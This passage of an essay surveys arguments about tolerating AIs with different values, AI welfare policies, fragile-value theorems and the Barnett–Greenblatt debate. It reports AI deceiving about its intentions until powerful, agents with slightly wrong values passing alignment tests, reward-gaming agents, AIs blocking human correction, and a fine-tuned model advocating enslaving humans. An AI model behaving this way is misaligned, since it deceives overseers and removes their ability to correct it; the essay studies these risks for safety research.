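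Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, and he cites an estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. But those galaxies don't belong to us, so he compares the dispute to two countries racing to settle empty land rather than one country invading another. A cosmopolitan may compete within the rules but may not attack peaceful people just because they would waste what they won. Carlsmith also thinks that if Fridman woke up among peaceful aliens who never suffered and made only paperclips, Fridman should mostly leave them alone. The Babyeaters of *Three Worlds Collide* don't test this intuition, because the crew in that story wants to protect children.

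The example is persuasive partly because the collectors are human. One commenter imagined them arguing over brands, splitting into sects, and still caring about friends and sex, and doubted that their descendants would want only paperclips forever. A paperclip maximizer would have no such disputes, attachments, or changes of goal. Another commenter doubted that the trades were consensual if everybody could see where they were leading and other groups objected. That doubt applies to real AI too, since people could agree to each bargain and still lose the future they wanted.

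Dividing resources might reduce conflict between agents with different values. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, consider giving 99.99 percent of resources to "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with much stronger interests than ours, and 0.01 percent to humans. A total utilitarian would get about 99.99 percent of what she wants. Ordinary humans might get more than 90 percent of what they want, since 0.01 percent of 20 billion galaxies is two million galaxies. If each side instead had an even chance of getting everything or nothing, each could expect, on average, only 50 percent of what it wants.

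The bargain works because one side wants little and the other uses its galaxies well. If the paperclip collectors took 99.99 percent of the galaxies, a cosmopolitan who cares about every galaxy would lose nearly everything she hoped for, even though she and her neighbors would live very well.

### Where tolerance stops

Carlsmith thinks the rule against torturing a child, even in a private home, will have to cover digital minds too once people can create them on personal computers. Enforcing it would intrude on privacy. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society will need to monitor privately owned computers. It may even need to monitor the thoughts of AIs, they add, since an AI could create conscious minds within its own mind and abuse them there. They suggest using a digital inspector that reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the inspection.

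A crude version of the problem arose in September 2026, when an anonymous programmer built a system that made chatbots simulate extreme distress, according to *Is AI conscious?* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) reports that this "AI torture chamber" followed research describing a "pain axis" in AI models. (Whether current systems feel anything is a separate dispute.)

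Carlsmith also doesn't extend tolerance to sadists or people who demand sentient slaves, because they can't get what they want without a victim. Agents who won't return tolerance are harder to deal with. He accepts that defending liberalism sometimes takes "hard power", but the commenter Seth Herd points out that an AI might lie about its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them, or sincerely change its mind once it had power. The paperclip collectors would raise the same problem if Carlsmith didn't stipulate their good faith.

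It can also be hard to say where a boundary lies. A commenter called tailcalled observes that parents override their children when they choose their food, send them to school or have them vaccinated. Society condemns child abuse mainly because of the harm, so it would be hard to distinguish abuse from ordinary parenting with a rule about boundaries alone. Tailcalled also worries that somebody could mass-produce the simplest mind that qualifies for protection, giving its copies a huge claim on everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman see a similar danger in elections. They argue that if people can manufacture minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote.

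Even a society that respects every boundary could end badly. Carlsmith describes a future in which all the conscious beings lose their property or die out through legal competition. So he thinks that even in a tolerant society, agents with good values need to hold some power.

### Whether to share power with AIs

Carlsmith thinks some AIs may deserve more than being left alone. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want on reflection. If we already shared the world with AIs that were moral patients and at least as intelligent as humans, Carlsmith says, the superintelligence's programmers should plausibly count those AIs' values too. It would be prejudice to exclude them because they aren't human, and if having different values were a reason for exclusion, many humans would be excluded as well.

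In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, argued that humanity should keep its options open, since it could always hand over power later. Christiano had made a similar argument in 2018. Carlsmith replied to Dai that the programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity.

Dai thought the cases differed. Programmers who refused to share would invite conflict, and small groups have a poor record of solving morality on their own. Humanity as a whole has made philosophical progress, but there is no comparable evidence that AIs can. This is a good reason to wait, though Dai would reconsider if the evidence changed. However, the risk of conflict would become a reason to include AIs once they were strong enough to fight over being excluded.

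Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed reasons why tolerance might not last, without committing to them. Attack might become much easier than defense. An AI that wanted allies could copy itself, so it would have less need to win others over. AIs might also be unable to trust one another, because an AI that shows its code to another may have no way to prove that it runs that code.

Carl Shulman addressed only the problem of trust. He suggested that two AIs could openly build a third to carry out their deal, then take turns handing it small amounts of resources. In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that such a plan fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. The less skilled side could instead design the enforcer and let the more skilled side inspect it, but humans dealing with a superintelligence might not be able to build one that works.

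Some AIs may have preferences but no experiences, and it is unclear whether we would owe them anything. Carlsmith is unusually open to tolerating them. He doubts that our concept of consciousness is clear enough for so much of morality to depend on it, and he imagines aliens who dismiss us because our minds lack some feature they consider essential. A commenter, Paradiddle, replied that this mostly supports the common view that we should be careful while we are unsure. Paradiddle couldn't see how something that truly lacked experience could be a moral patient.

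Another of Carlsmith's reasons is that agents can cooperate or fight whether or not they feel anything. This is a good practical case for keeping agreements with an unconscious AI, but it doesn't show that breaking one would wrong the AI.

### The conflict between alignment and ethical treatment

Respecting AIs may conflict with making them safe. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate the conflict with Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that an imaginary company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants to know whether she would ever harm humanity, so it tests her, changes her and tests her again. They identify ten ways in which it plausibly wrongs her:

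| Wrong | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes Emma for its own purposes while foreseeing the harm to her |
| Destruction | Deletes many of her copies |
| Suffering | Puts her through fear, betrayal and bereavement |
| Deception | Makes her think she has escaped, to see what she does |
| Brainwashing | Erases thoughts that conflict with its goals |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts, usually without her knowledge |
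| Exploitation | Sells her labor and pays her nothing |
| Confinement | Keeps her in secure virtual environments |
| Stunting | Limits abilities that could become dangerous |
| Disenfranchisement | Denies her votes, property and contracts |

The company could say that Emma's life is good for her overall. Bradley and Saad doubt that, and compare the excuse to that of a burglar who takes your philosophy books but leaves more than enough money to replace them. The company could also say that a rival would treat her worse, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. Engineers might also design Emma to consent, but she could agree to this only after they had designed her.

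The argument doesn't depend on certainty that Emma has interests. Bradley and Saad think it unreasonable to assign less than a 1 percent chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. In their story, one stage of testing involves about 10 billion years of subjective time across her copies, and 1 percent of that is 100 million years. They extend the argument to advanced successors of today's AI systems, some of which they expect to merit moral consideration.

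Bradley and Saad's most obvious remedy is a moratorium on more advanced systems until people can solve both problems. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to hold off, so they can oppose mistreating AIs without giving up much of their own plans. Anyone who wants to build powerful AI soon will find the conflict much harder to avoid. For those who go ahead, Bradley and Saad suggest several milder policies, including a tax that rises with an AI's signs of moral status and with how badly its owner treats it.

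Bostrom and Shulman say that giving an AI particular motivations isn't generally wrong, though some ways of doing so may be. They also propose that misaligned AIs may be owed compensation for the restrictions that public safety requires. Developers could save a copy of each AI and compensate it once society can defend itself against dangerous AIs. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 percent of an AI's budget on storage. This is a cheap way to make later compensation possible, though it wouldn't undo any suffering in the meantime.

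### What AI companies have done

So far, companies have mostly chosen measures that are easy for them to adopt. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish as its first AI welfare researcher in September 2024, according to Observer's *Anthropic Is Hiring Researchers to Study A.I. Consciousness and Welfare* (2025). In August 2025 it let two of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, it called itself "highly uncertain about the potential moral status of Claude" and said it was looking for "low-cost interventions". Bostrom and Shulman had recommended similar steps, asking large AI organizations to make someone responsible for AI interests and to try a pilot project.

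Anthropic also examines welfare before it releases models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, includes a "model welfare report". For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made welfare part of its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5, a later model, put its own chance of being a moral patient at 41 percent. Its estimate fell to between 15 and 35 percent after Anthropic gave it the draft system card and internal documents. The estimate is poor evidence of the model's moral status because it depends so much on what the model has just read.

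When Anthropic retired an older model, Claude Opus 3, in January 2026, it interviewed the model. Claude Opus 3 expressed a wish for somewhere to share its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a blog. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Does Treating AI as a Conscious Entity Make It More Dangerous?* describes the arrangement.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which takes effect on November 12. It applies only to extreme cases and exempts "model testing and research", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bans "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. The ban might therefore stop a hobbyist from torturing a model, but it doesn't cover the deception and retraining that make up much of Emma's story.

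Other companies have done less in public. Futurism's *Anthropic and DeepMind Now Quietly Investigating AI Consciousness* relays a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind and Meta have also hired people to study machine consciousness and AI welfare. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Eksperci badają, czy AI może zacząć czuć*, OpenAI remains skeptical and emphasizes "perceived consciousness", or how conscious a model seems to its users.

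Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks even Anthropic's approach is dangerous. In a September 2026 essay, he argued that the company is training Claude to think it may be conscious and have rights, and that this could make AI impossible to control. Cameron Berg, who founded a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness, told an interviewer that the surest way to make AIs regard us as a threat is to give them morally important traits by accident and then ignore the question of whether they have them.

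Both are forecasts about how AIs will react, and neither has much evidence yet. But Suleyman's objection is mainly to what developers teach a model about itself, and a company can let Claude leave a cruel conversation without teaching it that it has rights. None of these measures includes a right to refuse retraining or shutdown, which would directly reduce human control.

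## What has been proved about fragile value, 2019–2026

How much a cosmopolitan loses by tolerating agents with other values depends on how bad their futures would be by her standard. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a small difference in values can eliminate almost everything of value, but he relied on imagined minds that each lacked one thing. In 2019 Katja Grace asked for a more exact account of how complex and fragile human values are.

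### Fragile to what?

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) includes doubt about the fragility of value in a list of holes in the argument for existential risk. Grace compared learning human values with learning human faces. Nobody can write down everything that makes a face look right, yet models trained on photographs draw convincing faces without leaving out the nose. If a model can learn something that complicated from examples, perhaps another can learn what people value. She also doubted that one mistake would decide the outcome. If AI systems take on the world's work gradually and people can still change them, the outcome depends on how fast errors push the future off course and how fast people correct them.

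Defenders of the fragility argument replied that drawing a face is different from searching for the most facelike image possible, which may look nothing like a person. Someone else pointed out that a face generator's most probable output is an ordinary face. Both can be right, because a generator imitates its examples, while a search, like the one for Carlsmith's most catlike image, finds whatever scores highest. So Grace's example is more reassuring about AIs that imitate people than about an AI that uses a learned measure of value to choose among all possible futures.

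Other readers thought the question was incomplete. Fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so it depends on what changes and what happens next. A slightly wrong goal might be disastrous in a single all-powerful maximizer and nearly harmless in one of many limited systems. Fragility also depends on how we measure the distance between two sets of values, since goals that a person considers similar may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world.

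A short proof shows how much the measure matters. Let *f* be the value humans give to each possible state of the world and *g* the value an agent gives it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the two never differ by more than *ε* in any state. If *x*₍g₎ is the agent's favorite state and *x*₍f₎ is the humans' favorite, then

*f*(*x*₍g₎) ≥ *g*(*x*₍g₎) − *ε* ≥ *g*(*x*₍f₎) − *ε* ≥ *f*(*x*₍f₎) − 2*ε*

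The middle step holds because the agent likes *x*₍g₎ at least as much as *x*₍f₎. An agent that is never off by more than 0.01 therefore picks a future within 0.02 of the best one, so by this measure value isn't fragile. But to guarantee this, developers would have to limit the agent's error in every possible state, including states nobody has imagined. Checking how often the agent is wrong across a sample is easier but doesn't give the same guarantee, because even if the agent is wrong about only one state in a million, that state may be the one it likes best.

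### A measure pushed too far

Extremal Goodhart is easiest to see with numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). Total value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, but people's attention and the space on the screen are limited, so

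*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100

Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only *A* + *B*. Suppose it starts with *A* and *B* at 1 and *C* and *D* at 7, wastes nothing, and can't push anything below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total value at its peak | 10 | 10 | 20 |
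| Past the peak | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

For a while the proxy (the stand-in measure that the system optimizes) and the total rise together. Then the total falls as the proxy keeps rising, and the last 0.1 gain in the proxy reduces everything else by 2 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalize this to a human who cares about any number of attributes and a robot whose goal leaves out at least one of them. More of any attribute is always better but uses up more of a limited budget. They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed budget to increase an attribute that is in its goal.

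That needn't be terrible. In the example, total value ends only about 12 percent below where it began. Their main theorem says when the loss can be as large as you like:

1. For every level of value *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* is compact. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
2. Some attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough.

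If the first condition holds, then for any such goal and any *u*, however low, each missing attribute has a threshold. If the attribute can fall below that threshold, full optimization brings the human's value down to *u* or lower. If the first condition fails, this result is not guaranteed for every goal.

The theorem gives Yudkowsky's claim only limited support, because it requires that a neglected value can fall low enough. Well-being can sink into misery, so a robot that ignores it could do enormous harm. But novelty can't fall below zero, so if values simply add up, a future without it loses only what novelty was worth. For one missing ingredient to make the future worthless, the value of the other ingredients has to depend on it. Discoveries, for instance, might be worth little if nobody is there to enjoy them.

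The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human who can revise it regularly, each time naming the attributes where resources would currently do the most good, can make things steadily better as long as some attributes matter more than others. For this to work, the robot must not destroy resources for no gain, must move slowly enough for the human to react, and must not interfere with the revisions. They also prove that a robot does no harm if it leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was, though such a robot is hard to build when nobody has the full list of attributes. These results support Grace's emphasis on correction, but they give no reason to expect a good outcome from an AI that takes control and stops people from correcting it.

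### Training that almost succeeds

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, start from a more hopeful situation. Researchers train an agent until its values *g* pass a test of similarity to human values *f*, then release it, and it optimizes the world with ever greater power. Cross and colleagues ask whether an agent with disastrous values can pass the test.

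The proofs don't depend on exactly how the agent works. Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as any process that takes starting probabilities for the states of the world, a value function and a level of power, and returns new probabilities that meet four conditions:

1. With zero power, the probabilities stay as they were.
2. As power rises, the expected value of the target never falls.
3. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose target value is close to the highest available.
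4. The expected value of the target approaches that highest value.

When values have an upper and a lower limit, conditions 3 and 4 are equivalent.

They call *g* "*η*-catastrophic" if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, expected human value ends up at or below *η* as power *k* grows without limit:

lim sup E[*f*] ≤ *η*, as *k* → ∞

Here *η* can be anything from the lowest value of *f* up to, but not including, the highest. If it equals the lowest, *g* is called "catastrophic". The definition is demanding, because an agent that ends badly under some optimizers but not others doesn't count. The bottom of the scale may also be worse than anything in Yudkowsky's argument. If 0 stands for a universe of torture, a universe of paperclips scores higher, so setting *η* near the value of an empty universe better expresses the fragility of value.

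The simplest case is a finite world of *N* states. The test allows *f* and *g* to differ in at most a share *β* of them. Suppose humans don't value all states equally and consider none of them perfect, so that *f* is always below 1. Then a catastrophic agent can pass exactly when

*β* ≥ 1/*N*

In other words, any test that forgives even one mistake can let such an agent through.

In their example, two trains are approaching a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Humans most want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

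| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four, so it passes if *β* is at least 1/4. To see what it does, suppose all four settings start out equally likely and the agent uses a Boltzmann optimizer, which makes each setting's probability proportional to e raised to the power *k* times the agent's value:

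P(*x*) = e^(*k* *g*(*x*)) / Σ e^(*k* *g*(*y*)), summed over all settings *y*

The last column below shows how an agent with exactly human values would do.

| Power *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | With human values instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 0.00004 | 0.90 |

At low power the two agents do about equally well, and more power makes one better and the other worse.

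The warning can come much later in a larger world. Imagine a million acceptable states that humans and the agent both rate 0.9, plus one disaster that the agent rates 1. At power 100, the disaster has about a 2 percent chance because there are so many acceptable states. At power 200, its chance is 99.8 percent. Someone who watched this agent only at the lower power might reasonably conclude that its values were fine.

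The required test also becomes strict very quickly as switches are added. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so the test could allow errors in less than 0.1 percent of them. Twenty switches have more than a million settings.

### Whether broad values are safer

Things look better if humans consider some states perfect, with a value of exactly 1. If *m* of the *N* states are perfect and *f* takes at least three different values, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic agent can pass exactly when

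*β* ≥ (*m* + 1)/*N*

Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures. A person who considers only one of them perfect can rule out catastrophic agents only with a test that allows errors in fewer than 0.2 percent of futures. A cosmopolitan who considers 199 of them perfect can use a test that allows errors in fewer than 20 percent. No future can be rated higher than a perfect one, so an agent that still recognizes even one of the cosmopolitan's perfect futures might choose it. To be catastrophic, the agent has to misjudge all 199 and also overrate one of the worst futures.

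Breadth helps against smaller failures too. Suppose the agent wrongly rates one future worth 0 as perfect and is right about everything else. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts with all futures equally likely ends up equally likely to choose any future that the agent considers perfect, so the expected value is

*m*/(*m* + 1)

That gives 0.5 for the person with a single perfect future and 0.995 for the cosmopolitan. Her openness makes a difference in this model because each strange civilization she would fully accept gives a mistaken agent one more way to do well.

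But only perfect futures count. If she rates her 199 favorites at 0.99, the agent can rank a terrible future above all of them, and one error is enough again. Many cosmopolitans hold a view closer to this one. Soares, for example, would be glad of a great many alien civilizations but expects nearly all of them to fall short of a utopia.

The protection disappears completely in a continuous world, where states vary smoothly instead of coming in a list. Cross and colleagues represent such a world as a cube with any number of dimensions, [0, 1]ⁿ, which could record the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions have to be continuous and reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The test ignores disagreements no larger than a tolerance *α*, and requires larger ones to have a probability below *β* when testers sample states at random:

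P(|*g* − *f*| > *α*) < *β*

They prove that for every *f*, and for every *α* and *β* strictly between 0 and 1, a catastrophic agent can pass.

The proof constructs an agent that passes the test but most prefers a state humans rate 0. If the tolerance *α* is 0.1, the agent can rate every perfect state 0.95, and the test counts that as agreement. At one state that humans rate 0, the agent's rating rises in a thin spike to 1. A second spike drops to 0 somewhere else, so that the agent's values still span the whole scale. The spikes can always be made thin enough to keep the chance of sampling them below *β*. But the tip of the upward spike is the agent's single favorite state, so with enough power the agent ends up there. A cosmopolitan who considered 99 percent of possible worlds perfect would be no safer than anyone else, because the tolerance lets the agent rate all of those worlds slightly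 below 1.

The theorem requires the testers to spread their samples across the world. If there were only one worst state and they always checked it, an agent that passed could not be fully catastrophic, but it could still bring human value arbitrarily close to zero.

None of these proofs uses anything specific to humans. The value function *f* could belong to Soares's ant-people, who would have as much reason to fear a slightly wrong successor as we do. It could also belong to one person and *g* to her neighbor, which is why the same reasoning seemed to give us grounds to fear other humans. The proofs also don't establish which value function a cosmopolitan should have.

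### The right ingredients in the wrong proportions

An agent can also care about everything people care about but weigh it differently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only goals that leave something out. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth criticizes that restriction in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Proxies such as test scores for education or GDP for welfare are simpler than what people want, but a simple proxy might still respond to every part of it.

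Cross and colleagues therefore study agents that value all the same attributes as humans and always prefer more of each, but trade them off at different rates. They assume that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. Such an agent always pushes toward the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations where increasing one attribute means reducing another. They prove that an *η*-catastrophic agent of this kind exists exactly when humans value some point on that frontier at *η* or less, so the worst possible outcome depends on the frontier point that humans value least.

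Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals it serves (*a*) and how satisfied its customers are (*b*). It might give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many cheap meals as possible. Whether that is a disaster depends on how the owner combines the two. Suppose neither can be negative and the possible combinations satisfy *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1. If the owner's value is simply *a* + *b*, the best point is worth about 1.41 and the worst point on the frontier is worth 1, so even the worst agent achieves 71 percent of what was possible. Now suppose the owner needs both and values

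*a* + *b* + 100 × min(*a*, *b*)

where min means the smaller of the two. The best point is worth about 72 and the worst is still worth 1, so the worst agent achieves only 1.4 percent.

I think this is the most useful of the results for a cosmopolitan, because it says what kind of breadth protects her.

A person who can appreciate a civilization with much music and little friendship, or the reverse, has sturdy values because she finds most of the frontier good. Her values would be fragile if she required consciousness, variety and affection all at once. Yudkowsky and Soares want several of these features together, so their values are closer to the fragile kind.

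Full catastrophe is harder to produce here. It requires a possible combination that, compared with each of the others, is better in at least one respect and worse in at least one. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus with two such corners, but they don't think the shape is natural.

Researchers had already tested wrong weights in experiments. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. In a traffic simulation, for instance, the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions, and a faulty reward can include both but weight them wrongly. The researchers trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. They also looked for sudden changes in behavior as the agents grew more capable, like the jump between power 100 and power 200 above.

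Another small error is to value a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slight confusion of the two can cause severe misalignment. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 100 points, but the agent must then spend 1,000 steps doing ordinary things before it can try again. That averages about 0.1 points per step. If the reward also mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent ready to reach the goal, the agent scores highest by staying ready forever and never reaching the goal its makers wanted.

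### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that bad agents can pass, not how often training would produce them. They call the spiky agent "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural agents that pass a strict test to be well aligned, but they don't say how often training would produce those either.

The probability depends on how errors occur, as the railway example shows. Suppose training gets exactly one of the four values wrong, with each equally likely, and replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1. A fully powerful agent then chooses the crash only if the crash's value is the one replaced and the new number is above 0.9. The chance of this is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5 percent. On average the agent achieves 0.825 out of a possible 0.9, so value does not look very fragile here.

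But suppose there are a million states, none worth more than 0.9, and training replaces the agent's values for a thousand of them with independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that none of these numbers exceeds 0.9 is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴⁶. The agent's top-ranked state is therefore almost certainly one it has misjudged, so its choice is close to random even though it values 99.9 percent of states correctly. Real training errors probably aren't scattered like this, since a network tends to treat similar states similarly, but nobody knows how they are distributed across futures unlike anything in the training data.

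Cross and colleagues explain why the natural assumption that training favors simple value functions doesn't settle how likely catastrophe is. Simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and by choosing a suitable language one can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes. Answering that would require knowing which functions are simple for the training methods developers actually use.

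Some error seems unavoidable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that trained models never satisfy their objective perfectly, so developers can't reliably give a system the intended goal even if they specify it well. That makes a *β* of zero unrealistic, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are dangerous.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that training will misalign an AI badly enough to endanger humanity. He points out that an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being a threat. To be a threat, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care about something else so much that it outweighed their loss. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in small ways but knows of no example nearly that severe. He asked GPT-4o, which he notes was far from the best model, to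 imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research.

That answer is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by an instruction. But it can't rule out a spike, because an agent that passes the continuous test also agrees with humans about nearly everything anyone asks. Thorstad has a stronger case in asking for a reason to expect a spike, since the theorems don't provide one.

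Developers could also make errors matter less by limiting how hard an agent optimizes. Cross and colleagues recommend looking at quantilizers, which pick at random from some top fraction of the options instead of taking the best. Suppose an agent controls ten switches and ranks their 1,024 settings correctly, except that it ranks a disastrous one first. A maximizer always chooses the disastrous setting, while a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth chooses it about 1 percent of the time. The quantilizer also chooses the best setting only about 1 percent of the time.

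## Paperclip maximizers and realistic misaligned AIs, 2024–2026

The theorems on fragile value leave open what a badly trained AI would want. In his 2024 essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that many people fill this gap with a stereotype, something like Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, and conclude that a future shaped by misaligned AI would have almost no moral value. His evidence for what people picture is a poll of his Twitter followers. Barnett instead expects even misaligned AIs to want things that resemble what humans want, because the AIs that companies build learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

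### Barnett's argument from total welfare

Barnett asks what a total utilitarian should think of alignment work. A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of well-being, regardless of whose it is, so making AIs share human preferences is valuable on this view only if it leads to more minds or happier ones.

It might do so if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious. Barnett sees little reason to expect that, because companies would build aligned and misaligned AIs in much the same way. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, even though their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived before the Cambrian explosion, some 530 million years ago.

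Alignment might also help if humans were more likely than AIs to fill the universe with happy beings on purpose. Barnett finds this argument more plausible but still weak, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from wanting children, most people show no strong desire to create new conscious beings, and when they do create them, it is usually for some other purpose, such as meat. People also like to leave nature alone, while an AI without that preference might cover the same land with data centers full of happy minds.

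He concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral by this standard. The other moral views in his essay clearly favor it, since AIs that shared our preferences would want the people alive today to survive.

Christiano warned in 2018 that an AI might resemble an automated PepsiCo. Barnett answers that an AI maximizing PepsiCo's profits could still be conscious and enjoy its work. He thinks a person's desire for a luxury watch is not much worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip, because what matters in both cases is the satisfaction somebody gets from it.

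### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. He expects nearly all the value of the future to come from agents who set out to create it, and very little from minds that exist because the economy needs workers.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a civilization spends 99 percent of its resources on ordinary production and consumption, worth 1 per unit, and 1 percent on creating the best lives it can, worth 1,000 per unit. On average, a unit of resources is then worth

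0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

and more than nine tenths of that comes from the 1 percent. Now suppose an AI civilization divides its resources in the same way but has a different idea of the best life. Greenblatt thinks that even if two agents both want to maximize good experiences, one could easily achieve a hundredth as much by the other's standard. In that case the AI's average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

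He also expects humans who care about such things to have influence out of proportion to their wealth. If people who compete for status hold 90 percent of wealth, they may bid for land on Earth and the best-looking stars, leaving most of the computing power cheap for everyone else.

Barnett replied that selfish happiness counts as much as happiness created out of kindness. If agents spend the 99 percent on making their own lives as good as possible, and this is also worth 1,000 per unit, the human civilization averages 1,000 and the AI civilization about 990. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents have no reason to create more minds, so ten billion people would make very poor use of the available galaxies. He also argued that AIs trained by current methods will probably care about outcomes in the world rather than their own experiences.

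If Greenblatt is right about what AIs will care about, his argument is the stronger one, because any happiness in their future would be a by-product. But he says he isn't making a positive case for human control. He expects people who reflect carefully to end up near his own views, though as Carlsmith observed, nobody has yet defended the idea that reflective humans would agree.

Another commenter gave a simple model of why human control might be better. Suppose there are a million possible moral values and humans hold 1,000 of them, including the commenter's own. An AI that adopts all the human values gives the commenter's a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI that draws *S* values at random has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of drawing it and would then give it a weight of 1/*S*, so the expected weight is

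(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000

The misaligned AI does a thousand times worse, no matter how many values it has. Barnett objected that the next generation of humans could also have different values, and that utilitarianism didn't really exist as a cultural force 500 years ago. The commenter expected to have more in common with future humans than with AIs because they would share more background. The commenter also knew that training does not draw values at random.

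This dispute was partly about what "unaligned" means. Barnett meant the AIs we would get if alignment researchers quit tomorrow and companies went on training their products to be helpful and humanlike. The commenter suspected that such training, if it worked, would amount to fairly successful alignment. Barnett's AIs are therefore much closer to humans than the ones Yudkowsky fears, and both men could be right about the AIs they have in mind.

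### Experiences, complicated goals and good goals

An AI can have experiences, complicated goals or good goals without having the other two.

| Imagined AI | Has experiences? | Has complicated goals? | Has good goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious workers who enjoy making paperclips and want nothing else | Yes | No | No |
| The unfeeling maker of endlessly varied puppet shows | No | Yes | No |
| An unconscious machine that only deflects asteroids from inhabited planets | No | No | Yes |
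| Conscious rulers with elaborate tastes in cruelty | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unconscious steward that helps many kinds of beings live as they choose | No | Yes | Yes |

Barnett's example of conscious paperclip makers is a fair objection to the view that a stupid goal guarantees a future without value. But these workers would exist only to make paperclips. A civilization that wanted only paperclips would keep as few workers as it could, and when it ran out of other metal, it would have a reason to use theirs. The workers also might not enjoy their work, since fear and stress could be useful to a clever mind doing it, as another commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out.

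If we learned that an AI was conscious, we would know that it could be harmed and that its future would include at least one being with experiences. We would still need to know what its life feels like and what it does to everyone else.

There is little evidence so far that any AI has experiences. Barnett appeals to global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported workspace-like structure in language models. Anyone who accepts the theory should take that seriously, but the finding concerns how information moves through a network, and the theory's critics dispute whether such movement is enough for experience.

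The commenter with the million values suggested a possible reason why animals feel pleasure and pain while AIs need not. An animal learns and acts with the same brain, and pain is part of how it learns. Gradient descent adjusts a network from outside, and the network never receives its own score as an input, so it is hard to see what role pain would play. The commenter gave perhaps a 20 percent chance that something like this is the explanation, and called the number made up.

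### Models that turn into villains

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

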